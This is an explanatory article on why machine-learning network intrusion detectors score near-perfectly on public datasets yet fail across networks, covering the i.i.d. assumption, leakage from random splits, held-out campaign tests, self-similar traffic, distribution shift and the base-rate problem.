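# The i.i.d. assumption in security data and why intrusion detectors fail across networks

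## Network detectors and the i.i.d. assumption

A network intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when some of it looks like an attack. Most research on these systems now uses machine learning. Researchers take recorded traffic in which each record is labeled benign or attack, train a model on part of it and test the model on the rest. Scores above 99% are common, but security teams have been slower to adopt machine learning. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public traffic datasets, reports that only a fraction of monitoring teams relied on machine learning in the early 2020s.

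The test scores rest on an assumption common to most of machine learning, that the records are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Independent" means that one record carries no information about the next. "Identically distributed" means that all records come from the same probability distribution, including those the model will process after it is installed. Network traffic violates both conditions. How much this matters depends on what a detector computes and what exactly the assumption guarantees.

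### From packets to an alarm

Computers exchange data in packets. Each packet has a header, which holds addresses and control information, and usually a payload, which holds the content. A program called a flow exporter groups packets that have the same source and destination IP addresses, source and destination ports (numbers that identify a service, such as 443 for encrypted web traffic) and transport protocol. It summarises each group in a record called a flow, which describes one exchange between two machines. Some exporters write a separate flow for each direction, and others put both directions in one record.

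The numbers in that record are the features. Goldschmidt and Chudá list eleven common ones for one-directional flows: the five identifying values, the start time, the duration, a type-of-service field, the packet count, the byte count and the control flags that appeared. Two-directional records have fifteen because they include some of these once for each direction. Many datasets have far more features. CICFlowMeter, the most popular extraction tool in the survey, computes about 80, many of them statistics of packet sizes and the gaps between packets.

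Opening a web page might produce a flow to port 443 that lasts two seconds, with 14 packets going out and 40 coming back. A port scan, in which an attacker tries one port after another to find a service that answers, might produce hundreds of flows of one or two packets each, most without a reply. Both patterns are visible without reading the payload. Encryption hides most payloads, and *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) gives privacy rules and traffic volume as further reasons why detection has moved from packet contents to flow records.

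Flows can still reveal an attack because software carries out most attacks. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives three signs of automated tools: packets of nearly constant size, probes at regular intervals and traffic that runs almost entirely one way. But a nightly backup job can show all three, so they are only statistical evidence of an attack. How well they separate attacks from benign flows depends on what else runs on the network.

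In the last step, the detector takes a flow's feature values and returns a score, and the system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms.

### Signatures, supervised detectors and anomaly detectors

Older systems, many still in service, do not learn. Snort and Suricata compare traffic with signatures, which are rules that experts write to match known attacks. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) notes that such systems are accurate on attacks already described, but need constant updates and miss new attacks. A signature does not depend on how common anything is, so if it matches a particular exploit on one network, it should match the same exploit on another.

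A supervised detector learns from flows labelled benign or malicious. Typical models are neural networks and random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees. Training adjusts the model until its output agrees with the labels, using whatever features help. *Jev-IDS* (2026) notes that such a detector therefore works only as well as its training data represent the traffic it meets in use. Some newer systems supply labelled examples with each request instead of changing the model's parameters, but someone still has to choose those examples, and they can be unrepresentative too.

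An anomaly detector learns what benign traffic looks like and flags whatever deviates from it. Layeghy and Portmann (2022), in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained their detectors by deleting every attack flow from the training data, then tested them on benign and attack flows together. Because an anomaly detector needs no examples of attacks, it can in principle catch new ones. But it raises false alarms on rare benign behaviour, and it will learn any unnoticed attack in the training traffic as normal. It also needs future benign traffic to resemble the benign traffic in its training data, so it still relies on the i.i.d. assumption.

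### What the assumption guarantees

Write *x* for the features of a flow and *y* for its label, 1 for an attack and 0 for benign. Let *P* be a probability distribution over pairs (*x*, *y*). *P* fixes how common each sort of flow is and how likely each sort is to be an attack. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a university textbook, sets out the standard protocol:

1. The learner receives a training set of pairs, each an independent draw from *P*.
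2. The learner returns a prediction rule *h*, which here is the detector.
3. New pairs arrive from the same *P*. The detector receives only *x* and has to predict *y*.

The true error *e* is the probability that *h* mislabels a new flow from *P*. Because *P* is unknown, researchers estimate *e* by the measured error *ê*, the fraction of *n* held-out test flows that *h* mislabels. This estimate relies on the i.i.d. assumption. If every test flow is drawn from *P*, *ê* equals *e* on average, and if the flows are also independent, *ê* is likely to be close to *e* when *n* is large.

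Let *Sᵢ* equal 1 if the detector mislabels test flow *i* and 0 otherwise. Every test flow comes from *P*, so the expected value of each *Sᵢ* is *e*. The measured error is the average of the *Sᵢ*, so its expected value is also *e*. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) give this calculation in their lecture notes. It assumes only that the flows are identically distributed, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values even when the terms depend on each other.

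Being right on average is not enough, since any one test could still land far from the truth. Independence limits how far. Hoeffding's inequality covers averages of independent variables that stay between fixed limits, here 0 and 1:

Probability that |*ê* − *e*| ≥ *t* is at most 2·exp(−2*nt*²)

Call the acceptable chance of a misleading test δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for *t*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error lies within

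*t* = √( ln(2/δ) / 2*n* )

of the true error. For *n* = 10,000 test flows and δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is 3.69. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. A detector that mislabels 1% of those flows would, with 95% confidence, mislabel fewer than about 2.4% of all flows from *P*.

This result holds for every *P* and every kind of detector, and using it requires no understanding of the traffic. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook, calculates that about 15,000 examples are enough to reduce the margin to one percentage point at 95% confidence. That figure covers error in only one direction; the two-sided formula above requires about 18,400. Halving the margin takes four times as many flows.

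The bound concerns error under *P*, so it predicts error on tomorrow's traffic only if that traffic also comes from *P*. This is the second use of the identical-distribution assumption. If tomorrow's traffic comes from another distribution, the measured error may still be an excellent estimate of error under *P*, but that error no longer matters, and a larger test set will only make the estimate more precise. When independence fails, for example because one attack produces thousands of similar flows, *n* overstates how much evidence the test contains.

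The guarantee also requires the researcher to fix the detector before looking at the test flows, a condition that is easy to break without noticing. Seldin warns that a researcher who tries several models and keeps whichever scores best on the "test" data has used those data for selection, so they are no longer a test set. If the researcher fixes twenty detectors in advance and wants the bound to hold for all of them at once, dividing δ by 20 is enough, and the margin for 10,000 flows grows from 1.4 to 1.8 points. That correction is not enough if the researcher designs each new detector after seeing how the last one scored.

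Under the i.i.d. assumption, it also doesn't matter which records are used for training and which for testing, so it is legitimate to shuffle a dataset and split it at random. This is the usual form of within-dataset test, where the test flows are held out from the training dataset. Campos finds random 70/30 and 80/20 splits throughout the intrusion detection literature, often made without considering time order or which flows belong to the same attack. A random forest with default settings, tested this way on a popular dataset, had an F1 score (defined below) of 0.997. Researchers seldom state the i.i.d. assumption. El Mahdaouy and colleagues observe that researchers make it implicitly whenever their detector classifies each flow on its own.

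### Scores for a detector

The error rate counts all mistakes equally, which makes it a poor measure for intrusion detection, where attacks are rare. Goldschmidt and Chudá give an example with one attack for every hundred benign flows and a detector that catches 99% of attacks but raises false alarms on 1% of benign flows. With 100 attacks, the counts are as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
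| **100 attack flows** | 99 true positives (TP) | 1 false negative (FN) |
| **10,000 benign flows** | 100 false positives (FP) | 9,900 true negatives (TN) |

Accuracy, the share of correct labels, is 99.00%. A broken detector that never raises an alarm would get 99.01%. Researchers therefore report other measures.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.99 |
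| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.01 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.50 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.66 |
| MCC | (TP×TN − FP×FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)] | 0.70 |
| AUROC | area under the curve of recall against false positive rate | 0.99 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. Here it is one half, so an analyst who spent the day checking alarms would waste half of it. F1 combines recall and precision and is low if either is low. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true and predicted labels. It uses all four cells and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a detector whose alarms are unrelated to the attacks.

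AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate as the detection threshold varies. Computing it requires the detector's scores, because the curve covers every possible threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a random attack flow scores higher than a random benign flow, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A single confusion table gives only one point on the curve. The 0.99 in the table is the area under the straight lines joining that point to (0, 0) and (1, 1).

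Some of these measures depend on how common attacks are and others do not. Suppose the same detector, with the same recall and false positive rate, is tested on 10,000 attacks and 10,000 benign flows. Precision and F1 rise to 0.99 and MCC to 0.98, although the detector has not improved, while AUROC stays the same. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without the share of attacks in the test data, and F1 scores from datasets with different shares are not directly comparable.

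The Hoeffding margin also changes, because recall uses only the attack flows and *n* is therefore the number of attacks in the test. For the 100 attacks above, the margin on recall is almost 14 percentage points, even though the test contains 10,100 flows.

### The public datasets

Much of the research on whether detectors work beyond their training data uses five public testbed datasets. To create each one, researchers built a laboratory network, generated the ordinary traffic with scripts or traffic generators, and launched the attacks themselves.

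- **CIC-IDS2017**, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, covers five eight-hour days on a small physical network, with 14 kinds of attack and about 3 million flows.
- **CSE-CIC-IDS2018** repeats a similar scenario a year later on hundreds of virtual machines in Amazon's cloud, and has about 16 million flows.
- **UNSW-NB15** (2015) contains about 2.5 million flows and nine classes of attack, which its creators generated with a platform called PerfectStorm.
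- **ToN-IoT** (2019) mixes physical and virtual "internet of things" devices, such as sensors and household appliances, and includes newer attacks such as ransomware.
- **BoT-IoT** (2018) has 73 million flows from virtual devices of the same sort under scanning, flooding and data-theft attacks.

Their traffic mixtures differ widely. Layeghy and Portmann used versions of the last four that share the same 43 features. Benign flows make up 96% of UNSW-NB15, 88% of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 36% of ToN-IoT and 0.36% of BoT-IoT. On BoT-IoT, their random forest reached an F1 score of 99.82% in a within-dataset test. With attacks as the positive class, labeling every flow an attack would give the same score, and their simple neural network scored slightly lower.

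Rare attacks have the opposite problem of too few examples. By Campos's count, CIC-IDS2017 contains 21 flows of SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web form. Testing on all 21 would leave a margin of error of about 30 percentage points on recall, even if the flows were i.i.d.

Few recordings of real networks exist to use instead. Of the 89 datasets that Goldschmidt and Chudá examined, 17% have purely real benign traffic and 71% rely on emulation alone. Real captures are scarce partly because they contain IP addresses and perhaps message contents, so their owners have to anonymise them or keep them private, and anonymising removes information that some detectors need. A large organisation may also produce more traffic than anyone can record in full, and keeping only a sample of the packets leaves flows incomplete.

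Labels are probably the hardest part. Nobody can certify that a real capture is free of attacks, even experts struggle to classify suspicious flows, and an infected machine still sends benign traffic along with the malicious traffic. In a laboratory, researchers know which machine attacked and when, but the traffic is less realistic. The survey warns that traffic generators tend to produce monotonous background traffic, which makes attacks easier to detect than they would be on a working network.

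## Independence: many flows from one event

A port scan of one server can produce a thousand flows in under a minute. They all share an attacker, a tool, its settings and a target, so anyone who has seen ten of them can roughly describe the rest. The i.i.d. assumption treats these flows as independent draws, even though they all record one event, or campaign.

The testbed datasets contain many flows but few campaigns. According to Campos, 14 campaigns produced about 557,000 attack flows in CIC-IDS2017. One distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic, produced 128,025 of them.

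### Bursts in ordinary traffic

Benign flows depend on each other too. The classic measurements are in *On the Self-similar Nature of Ethernet Traffic (Extended Version)* (Leland, Taqqu and colleagues, 1994). The team recorded every packet on several office networks at Bellcore, an American telephone research company, in four sessions of 20 to 48 hours between 1989 and 1992. They counted the packets and bytes in each hundredth of a second, then examined how the counts changed when averaged over longer and longer blocks.

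If the counts were independent, the variance of an average of *m* counts would fall as 1/*m*. Leland and colleagues found that it fell much more slowly, as 1/*m*^β with β between 0 and 1. For one ordinary hour in August 1989, β was about 0.4. A block of 100 seconds contains 10,000 counts, and 10,000^0.4 is about 40. If the relation holds exactly, the average over those 100 seconds varies as much as an average of only 40 independent counts.

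Traffic with this property is called self-similar, because its bursts look alike at every time scale from milliseconds to hours. The usual measure is the Hurst parameter, *H* = 1 − β/2. It equals 0.5 when dependence dies out quickly and approaches 1 as bursts persist for longer. Leland and Willinger, in *On the Self-Similar Nature of Ethernet Traffic*, the conference version of the study, estimated *H* at about 0.75 for a quiet hour in August 1989, 0.80 for a normal one and 0.85 for a busy one. Engineers had instead expected traffic from many users to average out and become smoother.

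The proposed explanation is that each machine alternates between active and idle periods whose lengths have a heavy tail. The chance that a period lasts longer than *u* falls as 1/*u*^α, with α between 1 and 2, and combining the traffic of many such machines gives *H* = (3 − α)/2. If *H* is 0.8, then α is 1.4, and periods longer than one hour are only 2.6 times as common as periods longer than two hours, so a few very long ones dominate the traffic. Leland and colleagues had not yet checked this explanation against individual users. Web traffic later showed the same pattern, partly because web file sizes are also heavy-tailed.

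These recordings make it unlikely that benign flows are independent draws. A nightly backup produces many similar flows close together, and a detector that mistakes one of them for an attack will probably raise false alarms on most of the others. However, the recordings come from a single company and measure traffic volume, so they don't show how strongly a detector's mistakes depend on each other.

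### How many flows a test really contains

Dependence leaves the expected value of the measured error unchanged but increases its variance. Suppose a test set has *n* flows in campaigns of *m* flows each. Let σ² be the variance of *Sᵢ*, the error indicator for flow *i*. Assume that the errors of two flows have correlation ρ if the flows are from the same campaign and zero otherwise.

The variance of the total number of errors is the sum of the *n* individual variances plus the covariances. Each flow has *m* − 1 siblings and a covariance of ρσ² with each, so the total is *n*σ² + *n*(*m* − 1)ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the measured error:

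Var(*ê*) = (σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Independent flows would give σ²/*n*. The test is therefore as informative as one with this many independent flows:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose 10,000 flows come from 5 campaigns of 2,000 each, with a correlation ρ of 0.5 within each campaign. The denominator is 1 + 1,999 × 0.5 = 1,000.5, so the flows are equivalent to about 10 independent observations. These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on ρ. A correlation of 0.01 would give 476 observations, and a correlation of 1 would give five, one for each campaign.

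The Hoeffding margin was 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 independent flows, but for ten it is 43 points. This is a rough guide, since the inequality requires independence. Recording more flows from the same five campaigns would not help, and only new campaigns would add much information, because as *m* grows *n*_eff approaches 5/ρ, which is 10 here.

The correlation in the formula is between errors, so it depends on the detector as well as the traffic. It is close to 1 if the detector catches every flow in some campaigns and misses every flow in others. Estimating it requires measuring how the error rate varies between campaigns, and 14 campaigns are not many for that.

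The results in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) give some idea of the size of the problem. The dataset has 3.6 million flows, most of them from 126 capture files, each a separate recording session. Roy and Minu put about 80% of the files in the training set and the rest in the test set, and repeated this with three random assignments. Using only features of traffic behaviour, their best detectors had an average macro-F1 (here the plain average of the F1 scores for attacks and for benign flows) of about 92.6%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points across the three assignments. With several hundred thousand independent flows in the test set, the scores would have hardly varied, but here they depended on which few dozen files were in the test set.

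### Siblings on both sides of the split

Most researchers instead split flows at random, which adds a bias. A random 70/30 split of a 2,000-flow campaign puts about 1,400 flows in the training set and 600 in the test set. Even a 20-flow campaign has less than one chance in a thousand of landing entirely in one set. For almost every attack flow in the test set, the training set therefore contains correctly labeled flows from the same campaign.

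A detector could then score well by memorising. If it gave each test flow the label of the most similar training flow, the two would usually come from the same campaign and the label would be right. The score would fairly estimate how well the detector labels more flows from campaigns it has already seen. The random split doesn't measure how well it handles the next campaign, which is what a security team needs to know. Having flows from one campaign in both the training and test sets is a form of leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the detector during training.

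*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* acknowledges that its random cross-validation puts flows from the same campaign in both the training and test sets, which inflates measured performance. Leakage can be even more direct when detectors read sequences of flows. *ST-GAT* (2026) points out that overlapping windows contain the same flows. If each window holds 20 flows and starts one flow after the previous one, neighbouring windows share 19. It also cites Kapoor and Narayanan's survey of leakage in 17 scientific fields, which showed that leakage can change which model appears best.

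Removing duplicates helps only a little. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) found that the 2,540,047 rows of UNSW-NB15 contain only 2,016,862 distinct sets of feature values, so about a fifth of the rows are exact repeats. Its split kept identical rows on the same side, but the paper notes that two flows from one attack could still be separated if they differed by a single byte.

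### Holding out whole campaigns

The stricter alternative is to keep each campaign together. Campos trained detectors on all campaigns but one, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for every campaign. He did this on UNSW-NB15, CIC-IDS2017, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and CNS-IDS2017, a version of CIC-IDS2017 that other researchers rebuilt from the raw packets to correct its flows and labels. For comparison, Campos used ordinary random splits on UNSW-NB15 and the original CIC-IDS2017.

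The table gives the best F1 score on each of the three related datasets, with the precision and recall of the same binary detector. A binary detector only separates attacks from benign flows, while a multiclass detector also classifies attacks by type.

| Dataset | Random split, binary F1 | Held-out precision | Held-out recall | Held-out binary F1 | Held-out multiclass F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
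| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.997 | 0.801 | 0.474 | 0.596 | 0.506 |
| CNS-IDS2017 (corrected) | not run | 0.989 | 0.912 | 0.949 | 0.896 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | not run | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.767 | 0.288 |

On the original CIC-IDS2017, the detector looked almost perfect under a random split but missed more than half of the attack flows without one. The multiclass detector identified none of the Infiltration flows and classified only 0.5% of the password-guessing flows correctly. The 2018 result is also weaker than it looks. Attacks make up 58% of the version Campos used, so labelling every flow an attack would give an F1 score of 0.73.

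For UNSW-NB15, by contrast, Campos reports that a random forest still reached 99.3% balanced accuracy (the average of the recall on each class) on the binary task with whole campaigns held out. On the multiclass task it reached 38.2%, and it labelled many denial-of-service flows as "exploits".

Campos also trained a separate detector for each type of attack, which helped. On UNSW-NB15, all but one attack class then had recall above 95%. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, recall for DDoS rose from 0.2% to 68.4%, although only half of the alarms were correct.

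### What the fall from 0.997 to 0.596 measures

Campos attributes the fall mainly to leakage. But the two tests differ in other ways, and leakage may not be the largest of them.

The stricter test keeps flows from the tested attack out of training, but it also changes the distribution of attacks between training and test. The five denial-of-service campaigns in CIC-IDS2017 each used a different tool, so a detector tested on one of them was not trained on that tool's traffic. The DDoS attack, the botnet and the three kinds of web attack ran only once each, so holding one out removes the whole attack type from training. (The binary test appears to include these single-run attacks, since its published scores match the share of attacks in the full dataset.)

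Campos calls this a conservative test and argues that flow features do not record which tool an attacker used, so different tools leave similar statistics. But if that were the full explanation, a detector trained on four of the tools should catch the fifth.

Errors in the data probably matter more than leakage. On the corrected dataset, the same procedure gave an F1 of 0.949. Campos ran no random split there, but F1 cannot exceed 1, so a random split could have raised that detector's score by at most about 0.05. The comparison is imperfect because Campos also dropped unsuccessful attack attempts from the corrected version, but leakage alone still seems unlikely to account for a 0.4 difference in F1.

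Leakage and data errors may also combine to inflate the test score. Suppose a faulty rule consistently mislabels the flows of one campaign. Under a random split, the detector can learn the mistake from half of the campaign and repeat it on the other half, where it will be scored as correct. If the whole campaign is held out of training, the detector can't learn the mistake. On this reading, the random split was misleading mostly because it hid the labeling errors.

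The models also differed between the two tests. The random-split detectors used default settings and unbalanced data. For the stricter test, Campos limited the depth of the decision trees and discarded part of the benign training data. Depth alone can change the score considerably. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the random forest's F1 score ranged from 0.767 at depth 3 to 0.665 at depth 10. Campos also had to use days to approximate some campaigns, because the public datasets do not mark where one campaign ends and the next begins.

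On UNSW-NB15, the binary detector's performance hardly fell when Campos held out each of four parts of the dataset in turn. All nine attack types appear in every part, so the training data always contained the same types as the held-out part, from the same traffic generator. This result fits the view that a change of distribution causes much of the performance loss in detectors.

Other comparisons give mixed results. *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?* (Moczkodan and Ragab, 2026) splits CIC-IDS2017 so that all flows in a conversation, meaning those with the same addresses, ports and protocol, stay on one side. A random forest's macro-F1 across 13 classes was 0.78 with this split and 0.77 with a random one. This rules out memorised conversations as the main source of that detector's score. The result is only weak evidence about campaigns, because one campaign can open thousands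 of conversations, which can still fall on both sides of the split.

Roy and Minu come closer to the right comparison by holding out whole capture files. For a detector that used port numbers and application data as well as traffic behaviour, a random split raised attack recall from 79.7% to 93.7%. With behaviour features alone, the gain was about 5 points. Macro-F1 did not rise in either case, and for the behaviour features it fell from 92.6% to 88.7% because precision dropped. Precision depends on the share of attacks in the test set, which varies with the files held out, so recall is the better guide. The recall figures are still uncertain because the scores varied so much between assignments.

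A cleaner experiment would run the same tool several times with the same settings, then compare recall on a random split with recall on a held-out run. The difference would be due to leakage alone. Until someone does this on a corrected dataset, the safest conclusion is that random splits can overstate recall by several points or more, and that the 0.4 figure does not measure the effect of leakage.

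### From one dataset to the next

Campos also trained detectors on one whole dataset and tested them on the other, using the original CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The two datasets share features, attack types and many tools, but come from different laboratory networks. BA stands for balanced accuracy.

| Trained on → tested on | Algorithm | Binary precision | Binary recall | Binary F1 | Multiclass F1 | Multiclass BA |
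|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 → 2018 | AdaBoost | 0.877 | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.180 | 0.136 |
| 2017 → 2018 | Random forest | 0.897 | 0.683 | 0.776 | 0.376 | 0.163 |
| 2017 → 2018 | XGBoost | 0.996 | 0.235 | 0.381 | 0.392 | 0.174 |
| 2018 → 2017 | AdaBoost | 0.325 | 0.633 | 0.430 | 0.479 | 0.147 |
| 2018 → 2017 | Random forest | 0.538 | 0.401 | 0.459 | 0.759 | 0.197 |
| 2018 → 2017 | XGBoost | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.274 | 0.813 | 0.286 |

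Campos reads this as poor transfer between similar networks, but the held-out results make that reading less clear. The random forest trained on 2017 data scored 0.776 on the 2018 data, while the best detector trained on other campaigns from 2018 scored 0.767. Their balanced accuracies were also close, at 0.787 and 0.772. So in this direction, moving to another network did not lower performance beyond the drop already caused by a new campaign. In the other direction, the score fell further, from 0.596 to 0.459. The high multiclass F1 scores in the last two rows come from the common classes. A balanced accuracy below 0.3 means that the detector missed most of the others.

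Holding out a whole campaign keeps its related flows out of the training data, but it cannot remove a quirk that the campaign shares with others. In cross-site scripting, for example, the attacker plants a script in a web page so that it runs in other people's browsers. The evidence is in the text of the request, which flow features leave out, yet Campos's detectors had fairly high recall for this attack on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Campos suspects that they recognised something about how the laboratory simulated the attack, such as its packet timing or flow lengths. Both cross-site scripting campaigns in the dataset come from the same laboratory, so a detector trained on one could recognise the same quirk in the other.

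### Can the data show whether they are i.i.d.?

*A General Test for Independent and Identically Distributed Hypothesis* (Li, Mueller and Yao, 2025) proposes a statistical test that doesn't require guessing how the assumption fails. The test relies on the fact that if records are i.i.d., their order carries no information, so two records close together in the sequence should be no more alike, on average, than two far apart.

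Let *X*₁, …, *Xₙ* be the records in order, and let *h* be a function that measures how similar two records are. For each *t* between 0 and 1, add up the similarities of all pairs at most *nt* places apart:

*U*(*t*) = 1/(*n*² − *n*) × Σ *h*(*Xᵢ*, *Xⱼ*), over pairs with 0 < |*i* − *j*| ≤ *nt*

Let *u*(*t*) be the fraction of all pairs that this includes. Under the i.i.d. assumption, *U*(*t*) should be close to *u*(*t*) × *U*(1), the same fraction of the total similarity. The test statistic is the largest gap, scaled by the sample size:

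*T* = √*n* × max over *t* of |*U*(*t*) − *u*(*t*)*U*(1)|

To set the threshold for *T*, the test multiplies each record's estimated contribution by a random number, recomputes the gap, and repeats this many times. It rejects the i.i.d. assumption at the 5% level if *T* exceeds 95% of the simulated values. Li and colleagues prove that the test can detect clusters of repeated records and a sudden change in distribution, if the clusters or the change are large enough.

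They did not try the test on network traffic, but it rejected the assumption for four of their five real samples, including 400 hourly air-pollution readings, 79 snapshots of email between researchers, and the first 800 images of MNIST, a standard machine-learning benchmark of handwritten digits. It did not reject the assumption for the fifth, a transformed version of the MNIST images.

Attack flows in their recorded order should fail the test easily, since flows from the same campaign sit close together and resemble each other. Shuffling the dataset first makes nearby flows no more alike than distant ones, so the data will usually pass, even though the flows still come from the same 14 campaigns. Shuffled records are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely, and Li and colleagues note that this is a weaker property than being i.i.d. The test also compares every pair of records,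 about 50 million pairs for 10,000 flows and about four trillion for all of CIC-IDS2017, so in practice it would have to run on short stretches of traffic.

An operator would learn little from a test that rejects the i.i.d. assumption. Real traffic has bursts and daily cycles, so a test with enough flows will almost certainly reject. A rejection does not distinguish dependence from a change in distribution, and it gives no estimate of how many attacks the detector will miss. Joining the training data to the operator's own traffic and testing the combined sequence does not help either, because bursts within either part could cause a rejection even if the two networks had the same distribution. The operator would learn more from the number of separate campaigns in the test data and the detector's recall on each one.

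## Identical distribution and the ways it fails

A test with a thousand separate campaigns would largely solve the problem of dependence, but it would still measure the detector's error only on traffic like that of the network that supplied the data. The second half of the i.i.d. assumption is that labelled flows have the same distribution on the source network, whose data trained the detector, and on the target network, where the detector will run. *Pₛ* and *Pₜ* denote these two distributions. Any difference between them is a distribution shift, and its effect depends on which part of the distribution changes.

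### Covariate, prior and concept shift

The joint probability of a flow's features *x* and its label *y* factors in two ways, where the vertical bar means "given":

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*)

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*y*) × *P*(*x* | *y*)

The first line corresponds to drawing a flow from the traffic and then asking how likely it is to be an attack. The second corresponds to choosing attack or benign first and then drawing a flow of that class. Both give the same joint probability, but when only one factor changes, the kind of shift depends on which factor it is.

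| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | *P*(*x*), the mix of flows | *P*(*y* \| *x*) | Staff make more video calls, which are still benign |
| Prior | *P*(*y*), the share of attacks | *P*(*x* \| *y*) | The same attacks arrive ten times as often |
| Concept | *P*(*y* \| *x*), the label of a given flow | possibly *P*(*x*) | One company bans remote-control software that another allows |

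The categories in the table overlap, because prior shift usually changes *P*(*y* | *x*) too. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flow with features *x* is an attack equal the overall odds of an attack multiplied by *P*(*x* | attack) / *P*(*x* | benign). Suppose a pattern is 50 times as common among attack flows as among benign ones. If 20% of all flows are attacks, a flow with this pattern has a 93% probability of being an attack. If only 0.1% are attacks, the probability is 5%, even though the features of attack and benign flows are distributed as before. The term "concept shift" is therefore best kept for changes in *P*(*y* | *x*) that a change in the share of attacks cannot explain.

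Unlabelled traffic from the target network is not enough to identify which kind of shift has occurred. Tasche (2023) points out that many joint distributions of features and labels share the same distribution of features, so estimating the attack share from features alone requires a further assumption. Suppose that 10% of flows on the source network are attacks, and that 90% of attack flows but only 10% of benign flows are short. Short flows then make up 18% of the traffic, and half of them are attacks. On the target network, 34% of flows are short. Under prior shift, the attack share is 30%, because 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34. Under covariate shift, half of the short flows and about 1% of the long ones are still attacks, so the attack share is about 18%, while under concept shift it could take any value.

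Tasche notes that researchers often choose between the first two assumptions by asking what causes what. In intrusion detection, the attacker's decision comes first and the traffic follows, which favours prior shift. But prior shift holds only if an attack leaves the same features on both networks.

Amos Storkey's chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, 2009) treats covariate shift and prior probability shift as separate cases, but security researchers mostly write about "drift" and don't agree on what it means. In *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) distinguish "data drift", in which behaviours stay the same and only their frequency changes, from "concept drift", which redefines the behaviours. They also quote a formal definition under which a data stream drifts whenever its distribution differs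 between two points in time. If that distribution covers only the features, an increase in video calls (data drift) counts as drift, but a new policy on remote-control software (concept drift) does not.

Goldschmidt and Chudá use "label shift" for a flow that is benign today and malicious tomorrow, which is concept shift. Tasche uses the same term for prior shift. Readers have to check which probability an author means by any of these terms.

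### What happens when attacks are rarer

Prior shift is the easiest kind to calculate. Let *p* be the share of flows that are attacks, *R* the detector's recall and *F* its false positive rate. A fraction *pR* of all flows are attacks that raise an alarm, and a fraction (1 − *p*)*F* are benign flows that do. Hence

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Pure prior shift leaves *R* and *F* unchanged, because each depends on only one class. The table shows the formula's results for a million flows and a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

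| | 20% attacks | 0.1% attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack flows | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| Real alarms | 190,000 | 950 |
| False alarms | 8,000 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 96% | 9% |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.16 |

Attacks typically make up 20% of a public dataset, while even 0.1% is probably a high estimate for a quiet office network. The same detector would look excellent in a paper and be close to useless to an analyst who has to read ten false alarms for every real one.

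Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, uses this dependence to predict how a whole precision-recall curve moves when the ratio of positive to negative cases changes. In the simplest form of the rule, the odds that an alarm is real are the ratio of real alarms to false ones, *pR* / ((1 − *p*)*F*). An operator who knows the recall and the false positive rate can work out the precision for any attack share, provided the shift is purely a prior shift. For half of the alarms to be real at an attack share of 0.1%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095%.

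Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a site with a few tens of workstations that produces a million audit records (log entries of computer activity) per day. He assumed two intrusions per day, each affecting ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 were intrusive. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, even if a detector caught every intrusive record, only 66% of its alarms would be correct. At 70% recall, the figure falls to 58%. Recall matters little here because the false alarms come from benign records, which vastly outnumber intrusive ones.

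Axelsson then considered a site that could tolerate 100 false alarms a day. He grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so the false alarm rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. At most two real alarms would occur alongside the 100 false ones, so about 2% of alarms would be genuine. He judged from studies of industrial plant operators that people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

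His frequencies were assumptions, and he counted audit records, not flows. The share of flows that are attacks also varies greatly over time on a real network, since a flooding attack can produce most of the flows while it lasts. Even so, a 1% false positive rate is too high on an ordinary day, because a network with ten million benign flows per day would get 100,000 false alarms.

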